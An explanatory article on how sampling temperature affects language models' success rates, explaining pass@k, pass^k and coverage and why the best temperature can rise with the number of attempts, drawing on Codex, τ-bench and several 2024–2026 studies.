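# How sampling randomness affects which tasks language models solve and how reliably

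## How language models sample text and how success is counted

A large language model is a program trained to predict text. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, normally picking each token partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. The same model can therefore answer a question correctly one time and wrongly the next, and the share of correct answers changes with the temperature. Finding out what a model can do, or how far to rely on it, requires deciding how to sample its outputs and how to count the correct ones.

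### The dispute over GPT-3

People began arguing about this in public in the summer of 2020, when OpenAI gave selected users access to GPT-3, a model more than a hundred times the size of its predecessor. Users posted both brilliant and silly outputs. In Kevin Lacker's blog post *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test* (2020), GPT-3 correctly placed Toledo in the northwest corner of Ohio but also answered that a foot has two eyes. Lacker included the text he had put before every question but not the sampling temperature.

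The independent writer Gwern Branwen, who was experimenting heavily with GPT-3, wrote that July, "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." When the model failed him, he said, he almost always found a prompt (the text a user supplies) and settings that eventually worked. He particularly criticized temperature 0, where the model always takes its most probable next token. If that path leads to a wrong answer, asking again produces the same wrong answer. The same model might be right almost every time if it generated several outputs at temperature 1, ranked them and kept the best. He said this explained some of the GPT-3 failures people were reporting at the time.

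In *GPT-3, Bloviator*, Marcus and Davis (2020) conceded that rewording a prompt often gets a correct answer to a question the model had failed, but they objected that a user cannot know beforehand which wording will work. Their objection is about reliability, so a single success does not answer it.

The two critics, Marcus and Davis, also published their full list of 157 tests in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*. Their colleague Douglas Summers-Stay ran the tests because they had no access to GPT-3 themselves. He ran nine only at temperature 0, and the rest both at temperature 0 and at his preferred settings, which combined temperature 0.7 with two other adjustments. Marcus and Davis counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers. They rightly called these totals "essentially meaningless", because they had written the tests to be hard and had thrown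 out any that a game built on GPT-3 already handled.

The results for individual prompts, each run at temperatures 0 and 0.7, are more interesting than the totals. In one prompt, a dining table is too wide for a doorway. GPT-3 proposed sawing the door in half at temperature 0 and taking the table apart at 0.7. Marcus and Davis marked the second answer as a success, but their article printed the first. The article also printed a story in which somebody stirs lemonade with a cigarette and then, for no reason, founds the Cremation Association of North America. GPT-3 wrote that story at 0.7, and its temperature-0 continuation of the same prompt was a success. Gwern's point therefore holds for the table prompt but not the lemonade one. On the six biological reasoning prompts, GPT-3 succeeded four times at temperature 0 and never at 0.7.

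This list has only one output per prompt at the random setting, so it can't show whether GPT-3 would have solved the table problem nine times in ten or one time in fifty. The pair returned to the tests in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* (2022), where they ran 80 examples on a newer version and found some improvement. They used only temperature 0.7, so those results can't be compared across settings.

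### From scores to tokens

At each step the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A formula called the softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. If token *i* has score *z<sub>i</sub>* and the temperature is *T*, its probability is

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The program draws a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text.

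Suppose only three tokens are possible, with scores 2, 1 and 0. At T = 1 their probabilities are 67, 24 and 9 percent. At T = 0.5 they are 87, 12 and 2 percent, and at T = 2 they are 51, 31 and 19 percent (some sets add to 101 because of rounding). Temperature changes how much more likely one token is than another, but not their order. A token one point ahead of another is 7.4 times as likely at T = 0.5, 2.7 times at T = 1 and 1.6 times at T = 2. As T grows without limit, the probabilities approach equality. As T falls towards 0, the top token's probability approaches 100 percent. Engineers call this limit greedy decoding. Because dividing by zero is impossible, software implements "temperature 0" by choosing the token with the highest score.

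As a simple example of Gwern's complaint, suppose that the second token begins the only correct answer. Greedy decoding will miss it on every attempt, while at T = 1 about a quarter of attempts will at least start correctly.

Most systems can also cut off the unlikely tokens before drawing:

- Top-k keeps the *k* most probable tokens and discards the rest.
- Top-p, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*.
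- Min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a chosen fraction of the top token's.

In the example at T = 1, a top-k of 2, a top-p of 0.9 and a min-p of 0.2 would all remove the third token. (The *k* in top-k counts tokens and has nothing to do with the *k* in pass@k below, and the *p* in top-p is likewise unrelated to the success rate *p*. The clash of letters is unfortunate but standard.)

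### Why "creativity" is a loose name

User guides often describe temperature as a control for creativity. *Large Language Models for Cyber Security* (2025) describes high-temperature responses as more creative, unpredictable and even a little playful, and Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* says users of earlier models tuned temperature to trade creativity against determinism.

The formula gives little support for the name. For any given text so far, the model's scores for the next token are the same at every temperature. Raising the temperature adds no knowledge and does not steer the model toward originality. It changes only how often the model picks a token other than the highest-scoring one. Because each token affects the ones that follow, an unusual pick can lead to a line of thought that greedy decoding would never reach, but it can equally lead to something irrelevant.

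In *Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?*, Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2024) tested the popular claim that temperature controls creativity. They measured four properties of stories that they regard as necessary for creative narrative: novelty, typicality, cohesion and coherence. Higher temperature was associated with slightly more novelty and, more strongly, with incoherence. They found no relationship between temperature and typicality or cohesion. Stories differ from tasks with a checkable answer, but the finding is consistent with how temperature works mathematically, since raising it increases variety without favouring good variety over bad.

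Developers can no longer adjust the temperature on many of the newest commercial models. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) say that a non-default temperature, top-p or top-k returns an error on Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5. Google first advised developers to leave Gemini 3's temperature at 1.0, since lower values could cause looping or worse results on hard reasoning. It later began ignoring custom values, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* page, and Google's *What's new in Gemini 3.8 Flash* tells developers to delete the parameters from their code. The documentation for AI SDK, a third-party programming library, lists temperature as unsupported on OpenAI's models from GPT-6 onwards. Users can still ask these models the same question repeatedly, but researchers who want to vary the temperature mostly need older models or ones whose weights they can download.

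### At least one success

The one-attempt success rate, *p*, is the probability that a single output, at a given setting, is correct on a given task. A task here is any question, problem or job with a checkable result. The average of *p* over all the tasks in a test is pass@1, which is ordinary accuracy.

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of *k* outputs is correct, again averaged over tasks. For a single task with independent attempts, it equals 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>. If *p* = 0.02, each attempt fails 98 percent of the time, and a hundred attempts all fail with probability 0.98<sup>100</sup>, about 13 percent. The chance of at least one success is therefore 87 percent, compared with 18 percent for ten attempts, and 35 attempts are needed for it to exceed 50 percent. Each attempt still has only a 2 percent chance of success. A hundred attempts produce on average two correct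 outputs and 98 wrong ones, so using a correct output requires a way to identify it.

Picking a correct output from many samples requires a verifier, such as unit tests for a program, a proof checker for a proof, or perhaps another model. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) shows how much depends on the verifier. The paper introduced OpenAI's Codex models and HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python tasks with unit tests. The best model solved 37.7 percent of the tasks with one output each, and 77.5 percent when the unit tests chose among 100 outputs per task. Choosing the output with the highest average token log-probability, without using the tests, reduced the figure to 44.5 percent and lost about five sixths of the gain. Ranking by summed log-probability could even do slightly worse than picking at random, so the ranking half of Gwern's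 remedy deserves as much scrutiny as the sampling half.

Measuring pass@k takes some care. The obvious method is to draw *k* outputs per task and check whether any passes, but the result jumps about from one run to the next. Chen and colleagues instead draw a larger number *n* of outputs per task (they used 200), count the number *c* that pass, and compute

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

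The denominator is the number of ways to choose *k* outputs from the *n*, and the numerator is the number of ways to choose *k* that are all wrong. The fraction is therefore the share of possible batches that contain no success. One set of 200 outputs is enough to calculate pass@1, pass@10 and pass@100. In an example from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), 50 of 200 outputs pass, so pass@1 is 0.25 and pass@10 is about 0.95.

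Chen and colleagues show that estimating *p* as *c*/*n* and putting it into 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup> gives a biased estimate of pass@*k*. The estimate is too low on average, and for rare successes the error can be large. On the task with *p* = 0.02, an evaluator who draws 100 outputs and estimates pass@100 this way will get 72 percent on average, while the true value is 87 percent. Most of the error comes from batches with exactly one success, which this method scores as a 63 percent chance even though the batch did contain a success.

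*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) defines coverage as the fraction of problems that at least one generated sample solves. Pass@k is the expected coverage with k attempts. A coverage figure means very little unless the number of attempts is reported with it.

### Success every time

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) proposed pass^k in *τ-bench* for tasks that need to succeed reliably, such as rebooking a customer's flight. This metric is the probability that all *k* attempts at a task succeed, averaged over tasks. For a single task, pass^k is *p*<sup>*k*</sup>, where *p* is the probability that one attempt succeeds. The estimate from *n* trials with *c* successes is C(*c*,*k*)/C(*n*,*k*), where C(*a*,*b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. At *k* = 1, pass^k equals pass@1.

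The table shows how much the measures can differ on three HumanEval tasks. Chen and colleagues report the one-attempt success rate of their 12-billion-parameter Codex model on each task, and the other columns are calculated with the formulas.

| Task | *p* | pass@10 | pass@100 | pass^10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add one to each number in a list | 0.9 | over 0.99 | over 0.99 | 0.35 |
| Sum the odd numbers in even positions | 0.17 | 0.84 | over 0.99 | under 0.01 |
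| Decode a string with cycled letters | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.39 | under 0.01 |
| Average of the three | 0.36 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.12 |

The model is close to reliable only on the first task, but a user with a verifier can solve all three by drawing enough samples. Putting the bottom row's average rate of 0.36 into the single-task formula gives a pass@10 of 0.99, while the true value is 0.63. The formula overestimates because it assumes the three tasks are equally difficult, when one is easy, one is middling and one is very hard.

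The same spread between tasks appears in the τ-bench results. OpenAI's GPT-4o, acting as a shop's customer-service agent, succeeded in about 61 percent of single attempts, and its pass^8 was about 25 percent. If it had had the same 61 percent chance of success on every task, pass^8 would have been 2 percent, so it must have succeeded almost always on some tasks and almost never on others. Current agents' results also vary between attempts. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage data analysis, GLM-5.3-Flash solved 54 percent of one group of 48 tasks at least once in three attempts and 31 percent all three times. On another group, GPT-6 Astra solved each task either all three times or not at all.

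Estimates of pass^k for a single task are unreliable when there are few trials. *AgentWorld* (2026) gives the example of an agent that succeeds in eight of ten trials, for which the estimate of pass^8 is 2.2 percent and that of pass@8 is 100 percent. The paper interprets the 2.2 percent as the chance that the agent serves eight users in a row well, but an agent with a true success rate of 80 percent would do so about 17 percent of the time. With ten trials, the estimate of pass^8 can only be 0, 2.2, 20 or 100 percent, so it is imprecise for any one task, although the errors average out over many tasks.

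Both estimators also assume that the attempts are interchangeable. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) states that this requires earlier attempts to leave the outside world unchanged. If an agent cancels a booking on its first attempt, for example, its second attempt is a different task because the booking is already cancelled.

All of these measures are calculated from *p*, which depends on both the task and the temperature. Chen and colleagues found that a 679-million-parameter Codex model did best at T = 0.2 with one attempt per task and at T = 0.8 with a hundred, since varied outputs help more when there are many attempts.

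## How temperature changes the chance of success, on one task and across many

On any single task, the best temperature for a hundred attempts is the same as for one. The best temperature for a whole test can still rise with the number of attempts, but only because some tasks gain from a higher temperature while others lose. The usual explanation of Chen and colleagues' result, that varied outputs are worth more when there are many attempts, is therefore incomplete.

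### Two shapes of temperature profile

A task's temperature profile is its one-attempt success rate *p* plotted against temperature *T*. In *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026) measured these profiles for four fairly small open models: Qwen3-0.6B, Qwen3-8B, Mistral 7B Instruct and GPT-OSS 20B. The tasks came from LiveCodeBench (programming), MATH-500 (mathematics) and Hi-ToM (multiple-choice questions about what one character thinks another believes). For most tasks, they drew about 1,500 outputs at each of 16 to 38 temperatures between 0.075 and 4.2.

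Nearly all the curves had one of two shapes. Some started at *p* = 1 when T = 0 and fell towards zero. The others started at zero, rose to a single peak and fell again.

Apart from small hardware and software effects, greedy decoding either always succeeds on a task or always fails, and very high temperatures produce near-random text that almost never solves anything. Given these endpoints, a success curve with only one peak must either fall from the start or rise from zero and then fall. The substantive finding is therefore that the curve has only one peak.

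The fitting procedure did not allow a second peak, so the evidence for a single peak is a little weaker than the smooth published curves suggest. However, Orly and colleagues report that very few tasks departed from the pattern, and that most of the departures could have been noise. They left out tasks whose highest fitted success rate was below 0.1 percent, because a handful of successes is too few to fit a curve.

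On many tasks, the chance of success is zero at T = 0 but peaks just above it. These are usually easy tasks where the greedy output happens to be wrong and a little randomness is enough to avoid it. GPT-3's dining-table prompt may have been one of them.

### The greedy trap

When the most probable path leads to a wrong answer, the chance of success starts at zero under greedy decoding (T = 0) and rises with temperature. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, imagine a hard geometry task where 60 percent of the solutions people prefer use classical (synthetic) geometry and 40 percent use coordinates, but only coordinates work. They use the example to criticize a training method, but it also illustrates greedy decoding. Suppose the choice comes down to one token, with probabilities of 60 and 40 percent at T = 1. Greedy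 decoding always picks the wrong approach. At T = 0.5, 31 percent of outputs use coordinates, and at T = 2, 45 percent do. The share can never exceed 50 percent, so most of the benefit comes from the first modest increase in temperature.

Low temperature can also favor a less reliable method that still sometimes gives the right answer. In a toy example from *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026), the model can either guess, which gives the right answer 55 percent of the time, or plan and calculate, which gives it 95 percent of the time. Guessing is the more probable first step, so at T = 0.25 the model almost always guesses. Fully greedy decoding also guesses, but it gets the right answer because that answer is still the more probable one after a guess.

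Models that write out long chains of reasoning can also get stuck in loops. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) describes models that reach a contradiction, start again and repeat the same mistaken reasoning. The second most probable step might break the loop, but greedy decoding never takes it. In one experiment, greedy decoding averaged a looping count of about 12 and reached 44 percent accuracy. The paper concludes that a higher temperature can fix loops when the model's learned probabilities are only slightly off, while larger errors may need changes in training.

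### Accumulating slips

Randomness also creates mistakes. Suppose each token in a 500-token output has an independent risk of an error that ruins the answer. If that risk is 0.01 percent per token, 95 percent of outputs contain no such error, but at 0.1 percent, only 61 percent do.

A fairly small increase in temperature can multiply the risk of sampling a wrong token by ten. If a wrong token competes against one right token and has a probability of 0.01 percent at T = 1, its probability rises to about 0.1 percent at T = 1.33 and 1 percent at T = 2.

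Raising the temperature does more harm with a real vocabulary, which contains tens of thousands of wrong tokens. If 50,000 equally improbable tokens share that 0.01 percent at T = 1, their combined probability rises to about 1.5 percent at T = 1.33. Fewer than one in a thousand 500-token outputs would then be free of errors.

Du, Yang and Welleck (2025) build this imbalance into a simple model in *Optimizing Temperature for Language Models with Multi-Sample Inference*. They divide tokens into proper ones and a much larger number of improper ones with lower scores, and they assume that one improper token makes another more likely at the next step. In their model, the share of improper tokens rises sharply once the temperature passes a turning point, which would explain why text that looks fine at one temperature can become nonsense at a slightly higher one.

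Sampling is riskier for some tokens than for others. *Control the Temperature* (2025) examines the numbers in solutions to math problems that greedy decoding gets right. In one example, drawing "30" instead of the most probable number leads to a wrong final answer. A different connecting word elsewhere in the solution would probably have done no harm.

*Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov and Dong, 2025) uses this unevenness to dispute a popular argument that long outputs are bound to fail. In that argument, each token has an independent error probability *e*, so the chance that *n* tokens are all correct is (1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which approaches zero as *n* grows. The paper counters that only about 5 to 10 percent of tokens depend on distant context, and that the others become more predictable as the text gets longer.

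*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) defends a more careful version of exponential decay. It counts an error only when the model commits to a meaning from which it can no longer reach the right answer, so a wrong digit that the model later corrects doesn't count. The paper assumes that every step carries at least some fixed risk of such an error, which implies exponential decay. Arbuzov and Dong would reject that assumption because they think most steps carry very little risk.

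The disagreement matters for very long outputs but much less for the effect of temperature. If only 50 of the 500 tokens can ruin the output and each has a 1 percent chance of doing so, 61 percent of outputs succeed. The success rate is the same if all 500 tokens each have a 0.1 percent chance. Raising the temperature increases the risk in both cases.

### Both effects together

The two effects are enough to produce both shapes of curve. In the geometry example, the model makes a 60/40 choice of approach at T = 1, then writes 500 tokens. Each of those tokens has one wrong alternative, which has a probability of 0.01 percent at T = 1 and ruins the answer if sampled. The table gives the resulting percentages.

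| *T* | Outputs using coordinates | Outputs free of slips | *p* if only coordinates work | *p* if only synthetic geometry works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 0.25 | 16 | 100 | 16 | 84 |
| 0.5 | 31 | 100 | 31 | 69 |
| 1 | 40 | 95 | 38 | 57 |
| 1.33 | 42 | 61 | 26 | 35 |
| 2 | 45 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

If coordinates are the approach that works, the success rate peaks at about T = 0.94. If synthetic geometry works instead, greedy decoding always succeeds and any randomness lowers the success rate. The model has the same probabilities in both cases, and the only difference is which approach works.

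### A formula for when a higher temperature helps

Jeong (2026), in *When Does the Best Sampling Temperature Rise with the Budget?*, gives a formula for the balance between these effects. It starts from a simplified model that draws a whole output at once. Each output *y* has a fixed score *s*(*y*), and its probability is proportional to *e*<sup>*s*(*y*)/*T*</sup>. The success rate *p* is then the sum of these terms over the correct outputs, divided by their sum over all outputs. Taking the logarithm and differentiating gives

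$$\frac{d \ln p}{dT} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[s(Y)] - \mathbb{E}[s(Y) \mid Y \text{ correct}]}{T^2}$$

The first term in the numerator is the average score of all the model's outputs at the current temperature, and the second is the average score of the correct ones. Raising the temperature therefore increases the chance of success when the correct outputs' average is below the overall average, and decreases it when their average is above.

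Suppose a task has 100 possible outputs. The highest-scoring output, with a score of 2, is wrong. The only correct one scores 1, and the other 98 are wrong and score −4. At T = 0.5, the average score of a sampled output is about 1.9, which is above the correct output's score, so raising the temperature helps. At T = 1, the low-scoring outputs are sampled often enough to bring the average down to about 0.9, so raising the temperature hurts. The success rate is 12 percent at T = 0.5, peaks at 23 percent near T = 0.97 and falls to 9 percent at T = 2.

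Real systems apply temperature to one token at a time rather than to whole outputs. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) proves that the two procedures give different probabilities, and that token-by-token sampling at low temperature favours openings with many unlikely continuations over openings with a few likely ones. For example, suppose opening A leads to one completion with probability 0.4, while opening B leads to three completions with probability 0.2 each. At T = 0.5, applying temperature to whole outputs would select A 57 percent of the time, but applying it token by token would select A only 31 percent of the time.

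Jeong also gives a version of the formula for token-by-token sampling. At each step, it takes the average score of the possible tokens and subtracts the score of the token the model drew. It adds these differences over each whole output, then averages the totals over the correct outputs. If the result is positive, raising the temperature increases the chance of success.

In the geometry example at T = 1, when coordinates are right, the choice of approach adds about 0.24 because the correct token scores below average. Each of the other 500 tokens scores very slightly above average, and together they subtract about 0.46. The total is negative, so *p* is already falling at T = 1, as the table shows. A higher temperature therefore helps when success depends on a few improbable choices, and hurts more the longer the model has to keep making probable ones.

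### The best temperature for one task does not depend on the number of attempts

On one task, pass@k is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>, which rises as *p* rises. The temperature that gives the highest *p* therefore also gives the highest pass@k, whether *k* is 1 or 1,000. Slocum and colleagues point this out in an appendix, and Jeong bases the rest of the analysis on it.

More variety therefore improves pass@k only if it makes correct outputs more frequent. Suppose a tenth of the outputs are correct at each of two temperatures. At one temperature, the wrong outputs all repeat the same answer, and at the other, they are all different. Pass@k is the same at both temperatures for every *k*.

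Slocum and colleagues partly blur this point. They found that 30 to 40 percent of the solutions in batches of 128 were repeats, and they argue that higher temperatures help by reducing this repetition. But a repeated wrong answer wastes one attempt, just as a new wrong answer does. Repetition can be a sign that the model is stuck on a wrong approach, and in that case the problem is the low success rate.

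Jeong assumes that a verifier recognizes every correct output and no others, that attempts are independent, and that the temperature stays fixed across attempts. If a user takes the most common answer instead of using a verifier, success also depends on how the wrong answers are distributed. Suppose 30 percent of outputs are right. If the other 70 percent agree on one wrong answer, a large vote will nearly always go wrong, but if they scatter over dozens of answers, the right one will win. Arbuzov and Dong think this scatter is why voting recovers so much accuracy.

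### Why the best temperature for a whole test can rise

If one temperature is at least as good as another on every task, it is also at least as good on the whole test, for every *k*. So the best temperature for a test can change with *k* only if some tasks do better at one temperature and some at another.

Suppose half the tasks in a test are easy and half are hard, and that raising the temperature lowers *p* from 0.95 to 0.80 on the easy tasks and raises it from 0.001 to 0.01 on the hard ones. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved at least once.

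| Attempts (*k*) | Easy, low *T* | Easy, high *T* | Hard, low *T* | Hard, high *T* | All, low *T* | All, high *T* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.0 | 80.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 47.6 | 40.5 |
| 2 | 99.8 | 96.0 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 50.0 | 49.0 |
| 3 | 100.0 | 99.2 | 0.3 | 3.0 | 50.1 | 51.1 |
| 10 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 1.0 | 9.6 | 50.5 | 54.8 |
| 100 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 9.5 | 63.4 | 54.8 | 81.7 |
| 1,000 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 63.2 | 100.0 | 81.6 | 100.0 |

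The higher temperature lowers the overall success rate by seven percentage points with one attempt but raises it by 27 with a hundred. It is already ahead at three attempts, because by then the easy tasks succeed almost every time at either temperature. For any number of attempts, the easy tasks do better at the lower temperature and the hard ones at the higher, but more attempts make the loss on the easy tasks too small to matter.

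Measurements mostly support the example's assumption that hard tasks gain from a higher temperature. Orly and colleagues define a task's hardness as the number of attempts needed for a 63 percent chance of at least one success. They use 63 percent because it is 1 − 1/*e*, which keeps the formulas simple. If *p* is the chance of success on one attempt, hardness is *H* = −1/ln(1 − *p*), which is close to 1/*p* when *p* is small. They calculate it at the task's best temperature.

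On the mathematics tasks, the average best temperature for GPT-OSS 20B rose from 0.74 at the easy end to 0.90 at the hard end. It also rose for two of the other three models, but fell from 1.14 to 0.99 for Qwen3-8B. On the questions about beliefs, it rose for all four models. These averages leave out tasks that peak very close to zero. Slocum and colleagues found a similar upward trend with a Mistral model, although they varied a temperature-like setting in training rather than the sampling temperature.

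The range of temperatures that work well is also narrower for harder tasks. Orly and colleagues looked at the range that gives at least half of a task's peak success rate. On the mathematics tasks, this range shrank by about 0.4 for every tenfold increase in hardness with Qwen3-8B, but by only about 0.05 with Mistral 7B, where hardness explained almost none of the variation between tasks.

For LiveCodeBench they list the single temperature that solved the most tasks at each number of attempts:

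| Model | *k* = 1 | *k* = 16 | *k* = 256 | *k* = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.1 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Two of the models show the pattern Chen and colleagues found in Codex, and the other two barely change. The small dips mean little, because neighbouring temperatures performed almost equally well there. Qwen3-0.6B solved only about 5 percent of its 85 tasks on the first attempt even at its best setting, so it probably had too few easy tasks for a low temperature to work best at *k* = 1.

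### An explanation that points the wrong way

Slocum and colleagues also offer a more mathematical reason for the rise. The curve 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup> is concave, meaning it bends downward. They argue that higher temperatures increase the variance of *p*, and that this can raise the average by Jensen's inequality, a standard result about averages of curved functions.

Jeong correctly objects that, by Jensen's inequality, more spread between tasks lowers pass@k for a given average *p*. If two tasks both have *p* = 0.5, pass@2 is 75 percent. If one has *p* = 0.1 and the other 0.9, the average *p* is the same, but pass@2 falls to 59 percent.

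Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, get the direction right. For *k* of at least 2, they prove that

$$\text{pass@}k \le 1 - \left( (1-\bar p)^2 + \text{Var}(p) \right)^{k/2}$$

where *p̄* is the average one-attempt success rate and Var(*p*) is its variance across tasks. A higher variance lowers this ceiling. When they raised the temperature of a small Gemma model to 1.5 on school mathematics, the success rates became less spread out, but their average also fell.

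The same happens in the easy/hard example, where the higher temperature reduces the variance from 0.225 to 0.156 and the average from 0.476 to 0.405. At two attempts, the formula gives pass@2 exactly. At a hundred attempts, it gives an upper bound of nearly 100 percent for both settings, while the true values are 54.8 and 81.7 percent. The average and variance are therefore not enough to predict results over many attempts, which depend on the tasks with very low success rates and on whether a higher temperature helps them.

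### Jeong's condition, and a case where the best temperature falls

Jeong asks what has to be true for the best temperature to rise with *k*, or at least never fall. Differentiating pass@k with respect to temperature gives

$$\frac{d\,\text{pass@}k}{dT} = k\,\mathbb{E}\left[(1-p)^{k-1}\,\frac{dp}{dT}\right]$$

where the average runs over tasks. The factor (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*−1</sup> is the probability that the other *k* − 1 attempts all fail, which is the only situation where improving one attempt makes a difference. With 100 attempts, this factor is 0.91 for a task with *p* = 0.001 and practically zero for one with *p* = 0.8.

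The condition is that raising the temperature must bring a larger proportional benefit, or a smaller proportional loss, on tasks with lower success rates. In symbols, define

$$m_T(u) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\,dp/dT \mid p = u\,]}{u}$$

which is the average proportional change in *p* among tasks whose current success rate is *u*. The condition says that *m<sub>T</sub>*(*u*) never increases as *u* increases. The easy/hard example fits this pattern, since the hard tasks' success rate goes up tenfold while that of the easy tasks falls by about a sixth.

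Under this condition, Jeong proves that if raising the temperature slightly does not reduce pass@k for some *k*, it does not reduce pass@k for any larger *k*. Jeong writes the derivative of pass@k with respect to temperature as a positive number times a weighted average of *m<sub>T</sub>*, with weights *p*(1 − *p*)<sup>*k*−1</sup>. Increasing *k* shifts the weight towards tasks with low success rates, where *m<sub>T</sub>* is larger, so the weighted average cannot fall. If pass@k also has a single peak as the temperature changes, for every *k*, the best temperature never falls as *k* grows.

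This is a sufficient condition, and real tests may not meet it. Jeong ran no models and leaves the measurements to others.

He also works out a model with two groups of tasks, whose success rates change in straight lines. A share *π* of the tasks have *p* = *e* − *aT* and get worse with temperature, while the others have *p* = *h* + *bT* and get better. The direction depends on

$$C = \frac{\pi a}{(1-\pi) b}$$

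which compares the total loss from raising the temperature with the total gain, at one attempt per task. If C is above 1, the best temperature starts at the lowest allowed value and rises with *k*. If C is below 1, it starts at the highest and falls. In both cases it moves towards the temperature where the two groups have equal success rates, or as close to it as the allowed range permits.

If two groups of tasks are the same size and have success rates of 0.60 − 0.30*T* and 0.25 + 0.15*T*, with the temperature *T* limited to between 0 and 1, then C is 2. The best temperature is 0 for one or two attempts, 0.32 for three, 0.54 for five and 0.67 for ten. It approaches 0.78 as the number of attempts, *k*, grows.

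In Jeong's counterexample, the first group is only a fifth of the tasks and has a success rate of 0.7 − 0.6*T*. The other four fifths have a success rate of 0.2 + 0.6*T*, and C is now 0.25. The best temperature is 1 for one attempt, 0.97 for two and 0.72 for three, and it approaches 0.42 as the number of attempts grows.

With a single attempt, it makes sense to choose the temperature that suits the majority of tasks. At T = 1, the model solves tasks in the majority 80 percent of the time and those in the minority 10 percent of the time, for an average of 66 percent. At T = 0.42, it solves tasks in both groups 45 percent of the time. With ten attempts at T = 1, it almost always solves tasks in the majority at least once, so nearly all the remaining failures are in the minority. Coverage with ten attempts is 93 percent at T = 1 and 99.7 percent at T = 0.42.

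Jeong's condition fails here because the group with the lower success rate changes. Above T = 0.42, it is the group that a higher temperature makes worse. More attempts always give more weight to tasks that still tend to fail, and sometimes those tasks do better at a lower temperature.

### The tasks that decide the best setting

Orly and colleagues find that, for a given number of attempts *k*, temperature matters most on tasks that need about *k* attempts. They call this the Goldilocks effect. Models solve much easier tasks at almost any reasonable temperature and almost never solve much harder ones.

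On a task of hardness *H*, pass@k is 1 − *e*<sup>−*k*/*H*</sup>. One more attempt adds about (1/*H*)*e*<sup>−*k*/*H*</sup>, which for a fixed *k* is largest when *H* = *k*. If *k* = *αH*, the gain is *αe*<sup>1−*α*</sup> times that maximum. Making a task 1 percent easier has the same effect as allowing 1 percent more attempts, so the same formula describes the effect of a small proportional change in hardness, including one caused by temperature.

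The formula stays above 1/*e* (about 37 percent) of its maximum while *α* is between roughly 0.16 and 3.15. For 100 attempts, this range covers tasks with a hardness between about 32 and 630, which correspond to success rates between about 3 and 0.16 percent. Influence falls faster for easier tasks than for harder ones. A task ten times easier than the most influential one has about a thousandth of the maximum influence, while a task ten times harder still has about a quarter.

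In the easy/hard example, the hard tasks have a hardness of about 1,000 at the low temperature and 100 at the high one. The higher temperature's advantage peaks between those two values, reaching 35 percentage points at about 255 attempts. By 10,000 attempts the advantage has disappeared, because nearly every task gets solved at both temperatures.

Jeong reaches a similar result in a different way. When he writes the effect of temperature as an average over success rates, the weighting peaks at *p* = 1/*k*. He warns that tasks with success rates near 1/*k* may not determine the outcome, because a test might contain none of them or they might hardly respond to temperature. In the easy/hard example with ten attempts, no task has a hardness near ten, and the much harder tasks determine which setting is better.

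Orly and colleagues also tested the effect by changing how much individual tasks count when choosing the temperature. When they changed only the weights of tasks more than ten times easier than *k*, by up to a factor of a million, they could force a choice at least 10 percent worse in 22 of 43 cases, even though tasks much easier than *k* should in theory hardly affect the choice.

The reason is that they had measured each task's hardness at its own best temperature. Some tasks are easy at a low temperature but need roughly *k* attempts at the higher temperature that suits the whole test, much like the minority in Jeong's counterexample. When they instead measured hardness at the chosen temperature and reweighted only tasks more than about 30 times easier than *k*, the choice never got even 1 percent worse.

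The relative difficulty of a set of tasks is a poor guide to its best temperature. Orly and colleagues compared each full test with natural subsets, such as a single subject or difficulty level. In 1,526 cases, both the typical hardness and the best temperature differed from those of the full test, but the temperature moved in the expected direction in only 807, just over half. But keeping the full test's temperature rarely reduced performance much. The loss reached 10 percent in only 15 of 2,688 cases, all with four or fewer attempts.

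## Experiments that count the tasks solved at least once

Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature for Codex was 0.2 with one attempt per task and 0.8 with a hundred. This result came from one small model and one set of short Python tasks, but later experiments with newer models mostly confirm it. Their results conflict on whether a mix of temperatures can solve tasks that no single temperature solves.

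### From Codex to very large samples

Brown and colleagues showed in *Large Language Monkeys* that repeated sampling can raise coverage. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bug reports from open-source Python projects, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9 percent of the bugs with one attempt per bug and 56 percent with 250 attempts. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *S\**, note that coverage in such experiments keeps growing even at ten thousand to a million samples per task.

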